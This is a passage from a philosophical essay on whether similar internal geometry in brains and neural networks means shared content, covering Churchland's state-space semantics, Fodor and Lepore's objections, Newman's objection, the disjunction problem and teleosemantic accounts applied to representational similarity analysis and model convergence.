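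The smaller networks recognised people accurately but differed almost completely in which people they represented as similar. If content depends on position among the prototypes, as Churchland held, these networks had different concepts of the same people. Townsend's colour networks fit Churchland's view better, since they arranged colours consistently and matched human colour judgements.

### Neural axes and semantic axes

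Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that it answers a different question. Each axis of a semantic space stands for a property, such as the width of a nose, while each axis of a neural space stands for the activity of one neuron. Laakso and Cottrell compared neural spaces, so anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about meaning still has to show that similar arrangements of brain states have similar contents.

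Fodor and Lepore add that physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, doesn't justify the step from shared structure to shared content. It may imply that brain states of exactly the same type have the same content, but it implies nothing about states that merely correspond under some mapping between two brains. Laakso and Cottrell assume this step in their own argument. They reason that if closeness in activation space captures meaning, as Churchland claims, then two points mean the same when they stand in the same distance relations. Their experiments measure the distances but don't test whether closeness captures meaning.

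One of Fodor and Lepore's counterexamples is less successful. In it, one person compares things only by hardness, colour and weight. Another also compares them by how alive they are, and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. Both may put rocks in the same place on the three shared axes, yet they hardly have the same concept of a rock. This is a good objection to matching people on their shared axes alone, but not to comparing distances between patterns, because those distances reflect all the axes.

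Suppose that on the shared axes a rock is 1 away from a brick, and a turtle is 3 away from each of them. The second person's extra axis puts the brick at 0, the turtle at 4 and the rock at 5. For that person the rock is 5.1 from the brick but 3.2 from the turtle, and the brick is 5 from the turtle. The two people's distances correlate at −0.54, so Laakso and Cottrell's measure would detect the disagreement. The measure would miss it only if the researcher tested things that the second person considers equally alive.

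Fodor and Lepore's other example is harder to answer. One person knows roughly how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. How many such differences can there be before their concepts of Nebraska are no longer similar? A correlation gives a degree of similarity, but there is no principle for deciding which differences count or how heavily to weigh them.

They also doubt that similar content could replace identical content. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Zircons resemble diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond won't necessarily buy a zircon. The zircon example compares two concepts in one person's mind, though, and Churchland needs similarity only between different people's concepts. A jeweller and a customer can each reason consistently with their own concept of a diamond.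 The coma example is a bigger problem for Churchland, because two people with slightly different concepts of death could disagree about whether the sentence is true without either being mistaken.

### Six hues and twelve relabellings

Laakso and Cottrell knew which colour sample had produced each pattern. Without those labels, the distances between patterns may not be enough to work out which colour produced each one, even if the arrangement matches perfectly.

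Suppose a brain places red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta at equal intervals round a circle. Moving every label one place along leaves the distance between each pair of colours unchanged. There are six such rotations, counting the one that moves nothing, and each has a mirror image with the hues in reverse order. So 12 of the 720 ways to label the points preserve every distance, though an irregular arrangement allows fewer.

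| Arrangement of the six hues | Labellings that preserve every distance |
|---|---|
| Equally spaced on a circle | 12 |
| One hue moved outwards from the centre | 2 |
| One hue moved along the circle towards a neighbour | 1 |

This bears on the inverted spectrum, a puzzle John Locke discussed in the seventeenth century. Two people both call tomatoes red and grass green, but tomatoes look to one of them the way grass looks to the other. If colours had the symmetry of the six hues, the two could agree about every similarity between colours and never discover the difference.

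Human colour experience is irregular. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so exchanging them would change how each compares with white. Kawakita and colleagues could match colours between groups of people without using labels only because the similarities were irregular enough. This is a good reason to reject a simple swap of colours between two people who make the same similarity judgements, but one of them could still have a completely different set of experiences related to one another in the same way.

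*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) provides the most direct test of how much the relations between units can determine what they represent. Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, scrambled the order of their ten output units, and then tried to work out which digit each unit stood for using only the relations between the units. He measured these relations by the cosines between the units' lists of incoming weights.

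Lässig averaged the tables of cosines from five networks whose units he could identify. For each of ten other networks, he tried all 3,628,800 orders of the units and chose the one that best matched the average. Some of the networks had trained with dropout, which switched off a random 20% of the hidden units at each step.

| Training | Output units identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
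| Standard | 38% |
| With dropout | 100% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the dropout networks, the correct order fitted far better than any other, while in the standard networks many wrong orders fitted almost as well. When Lässig used only two output units, accuracy was exactly at chance, because two units have only one relation between them and swapping them leaves it unchanged. Accuracy relative to chance rose with every unit he added.

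The perfect score shows that the relations inside a network can be irregular enough to single out one labelling, but not that they give a unit its meaning. The names of the digits came from the five reference networks, whose labels Lässig knew from the training data. A network trained on ten other shapes with the same pattern of resemblances would wrongly be given the same names. Lässig replies that his method discovers a structure in the networks instead of imposing one, and that a decoder could also learn to infer the context. A separate classifier could tell from the output weights of dropout networks, with 99.8% accuracy, whether a network had learned digits or items of clothing, but that classifier also learned from labelled examples.

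The 38% is awkward for the view that relations alone determine content. The standard networks recognised digits about as well as the dropout networks, but if only the relations between output units mattered, it would be much less definite what the standard networks' units stood for. Relations elsewhere in the network might help settle this, but the units' role in naming digits already seems enough to identify what they stand for.

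In *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology*, Rainey (2024) makes a related argument about people. He discusses an experiment in which Tang and colleagues used a language model to turn brain scans of people listening to stories into text. People who had read only this text could answer 9 of 16 questions about the original story. Rainey argues that the method attaches labels to brain states and doesn't recover their meaning. He is right that the labels came from earlier scans, in which the researchers knew what each person was hearing. But the method could not have worked on new stories unless brain responses varied systematically with some features of the stories.

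### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related, not what the parts are like in themselves. Newman replied that we claim almost nothing about the world if we say only that it has a certain structure.

The patterns for the cup, key and shoe are 3, 4 and 5 apart. One can define a relation that assigns the same numbers to the pairs in any set of three things. For the Moon, a teaspoon and Queen Victoria, it could assign 3 to the Moon and the teaspoon, 4 to the Moon and Queen Victoria, and 5 to the teaspoon and Queen Victoria. This is a valid relation in mathematics, where a relation is just a list of which things go with which. The three patterns therefore share a structure with every set of three things, and would represent all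 of them if shared structure were enough for representation.

The usual answer is that only some relations count. They might have to be natural relations, such as similarity in shape or distance in space, rather than arbitrary lists, or they might have to be relations that the system can use. The smell circuits described earlier use such a relation, since the overlap between the patterns for lemon and orange affects how an animal that has learned about lemon responds to orange. But in the networks that Braun and colleagues altered, the distances between hidden patterns changed while the outputs stayed the same, so it is doubtful that those distances represented anything to the rest of the network.

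Someone who makes a structural claim also has to say which relation in the world the patterns match. Dogs may be close to wolves in ancestry, but they are closer to cats in where they live. Fodor and Lepore make a similar point about Churchland's face space. If one of its axes measured the person's weight instead of nose width, distances in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike.

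Newman's objection doesn't make the results of similarity measures trivial, because researchers choose the distance measure and decide which patterns to pair before they calculate a score. The score can then be low, as it is when captions are randomly assigned to pictures. The objection applies when someone infers what two systems represent from a match between them, because other things could be related in the same way.

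Shimon Edelman's theory of vision partly answers this objection. In a 1998 paper, he argued that representation is representation of similarities, building on Shepard and Chipman's idea of a second-order isomorphism. He proposed that the visual system has units tuned to familiar shapes and represents a new object by the pattern of activity it produces across them. If a small change in an object's shape causes a small change in this pattern, objects with similar shapes will produce similar patterns. The theory thus specifies which relation in the world matters and explains how it produces the matching relation in the brain, which rules out the Moon and the teaspoon. But it does so by adding a causal link to the structure, and causal links alone don't settle what is represented either.

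### Many causes for one pattern

A pattern that occurs whenever someone sees a dog also occurs whenever light reflects from a dog in a certain way and whenever a certain image falls on the retina. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, ask which of these the pattern represents. They also describe a worse difficulty, which Fodor called the disjunction problem. In poor light, a horse may cause the same pattern. It seems that the person has mistaken the horse for a dog. But if a pattern represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person has made no mistake.

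Comparing two systems doesn't solve this. If horses in poor light produce the dog pattern in both brains, the two geometries will match whether the patterns represent only dogs or everything that produces them. The same problem arises with Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks. Networks with the real encoding received measurements of reflected light, while those with the sequential encoding received only a sample's number in a list. The hidden patterns varied with colour in both, but in the sequential networks this was only because the list was sorted by colour. A similarity score between the two kinds of network cannot show whether the sequential ones represent colours or positions in a list.

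Externalism goes further and holds that what a state represents depends partly on the person's surroundings and history, so two people could be exactly alike inside and still have thoughts about different things. Hilary Putnam's 1975 example is a distant planet where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. According to Putnam, when someone on Earth and a duplicate on that planet both say "water", they refer to different liquids, even if neither knows any chemistry.

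Two copies of an artificial network can differ in what they represent, like the watches set to London and Tokyo time. An engineer might install one copy to count cars at a road junction and another to count cars in a racing game. Given the same images, the copies would go through identical states, but the first would be counting vehicles and the second drawings of vehicles.

Many philosophers accept Putnam's example but think that duplicates also share a kind of content that doesn't depend on their surroundings, such as how the liquid looks and how they expect it to behave. Lässig assumes a view like this about conscious experience, and he says that his argument depends on it. If this narrow content exists, it is much more plausible that internal structure determines it, but structure still wouldn't determine which liquid, or which cars, a state is about.

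### Use and success

Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan and others developed, offer one response to the disjunction problem. They hold that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that it gets this function from how it helped the system or its ancestors succeed. Suppose an animal's response to dogs survived because it helped the animal's ancestors avoid dogs. On this view, the pattern behind the response represents dogs. If a horse in the fog triggers the pattern, that is an error, because responding to a horse doesn't provide the benefit that explains why the response survived.

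A well-known objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect copy of a person that forms by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on the classical theory none of his brain states represents anything, although he behaves exactly as the original would. As Landau and Keren explain, Nicholas Shea accepts this consequence when Swampman first appears. But in Shea's account, functions can also come from learning and feedback. Once Swampman has interacted with the world for a while and success has established some of his responses, his states can represent things.

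This account also applies to trained networks, although they did not evolve. Training adjusted the weights of both kinds of colour network according to whether they named the right colour. A hidden pattern that leads to the answer "green" contributes to success only when the sample is green. Such a pattern therefore arguably represents green in both networks, even though one of them receives only list numbers and their geometries may correlate at just 0.3. If so, two systems can represent the same thing without sharing much structure.

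In Shea's account, structure can still determine content when the system uses it, as a rat does if it plans a shortcut using the relations between its brain's patterns for places. This condition also answers Newman's objection, because a system can't use an arbitrary relation that exists only on a list. The account has difficulty determining exactly what is represented. When a frog catches a fly, it also catches some food and a small dark moving thing. Philosophers disagree about which of these three the frog's brain represents, and the frog's success alone may not decide it.

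In *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, Roskies (2021) assesses what RSA can contribute if representations need this kind of function. She argues that voxels are only "proxy vehicles". A voxel's value is a scanner measurement, so it can't cause anything in the brain, but a reliable pattern across voxels is evidence that neurons in that region carry the content. She calls the representations RSA identifies provisional and the results "informative without being determinative", because other interpretations with the same geometry remain possible.

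Roskies thinks the biggest gap in RSA is that it doesn't show whether later stages of processing use the information. Linking the geometry to behaviour can narrow this gap. She cites a study by Charest and colleagues in which people looked at objects from their own lives. Differences between people in the geometry of their brain responses predicted differences in which of these objects they judged to be similar. The researchers did not intervene on the brain, so the geometry may not have caused the judgements, but the result is better evidence of use than a match between two brains.

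Roskies also suggests how RSA could help identify errors. Earlier research found that one part of the visual cortex arranges animals by how dangerous they are as predators. Suppose that in this region a person's response to a mouse falls among the responses to lions and bears, but in other regions it falls in its normal place. One could then say that this person's brain misrepresents the mouse as dangerous, especially if the person also ran away from mice. This proposal depends on the region having a function, since otherwise the response would be unusual but not mistaken.

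Roskies defends RSA partly by comparing it with older work in psychology. In 1971 Shepard and Metzler found that people take longer to judge whether two drawings show the same object when one is turned further from the other. Psychologists took this as evidence that people rotate a mental image, although reaction times don't show which brain states are involved. Roskies argues that RSA deserves at least as much credit, because it also indicates where those states might be. The comparison is fair for studies that relate geometry to behaviour. But many uses of RSA don't explain any particular behaviour, whereas the mental images were meant to explain the reaction times.

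### What claims about convergence would need

Landau and Keren apply these ideas to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They object to inferring from similar encodings that models represent the structure of reality, though they don't object to machine-learning researchers calling any useful internal encoding a "representation". To support the inference, researchers would have to identify which states in a model carry content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and show what they cause inside the model.

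Landau and Keren think that Gröger and colleagues' results show the practical importance of the disjunction problem, since much of the apparent convergence disappeared after correcting for chance. But chance similarity and the disjunction problem seem to be separate issues. The correction helps establish whether two models are really similar. Even if they were perfectly similar, and not by chance, it would still be unclear whether their patterns represented dogs, pictures of dogs or the word "dog".

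The question of function is particularly difficult when comparing an image model with a language model. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, so one could argue that its states have the function of tracking words, not animals. A defender could reply that the model predicts text well partly because its states track facts about animals, and that this explains their role. Landau and Keren suggest comparing what models' activations do in particular tasks. For example, a researcher could find a state in each model that seems to represent dogs, change it, and check whether the model makes mistakes about dogs in particular. The researcher would also need cases where the usual descriptions don't match the world, such as a breed of dog that most texts describe wrongly.

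Landau and Keren acknowledge a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, that models may be converging on the same statistical description of whatever produces their data. That claim doesn't require a theory of content, and better similarity measures and controls could confirm or refute it.
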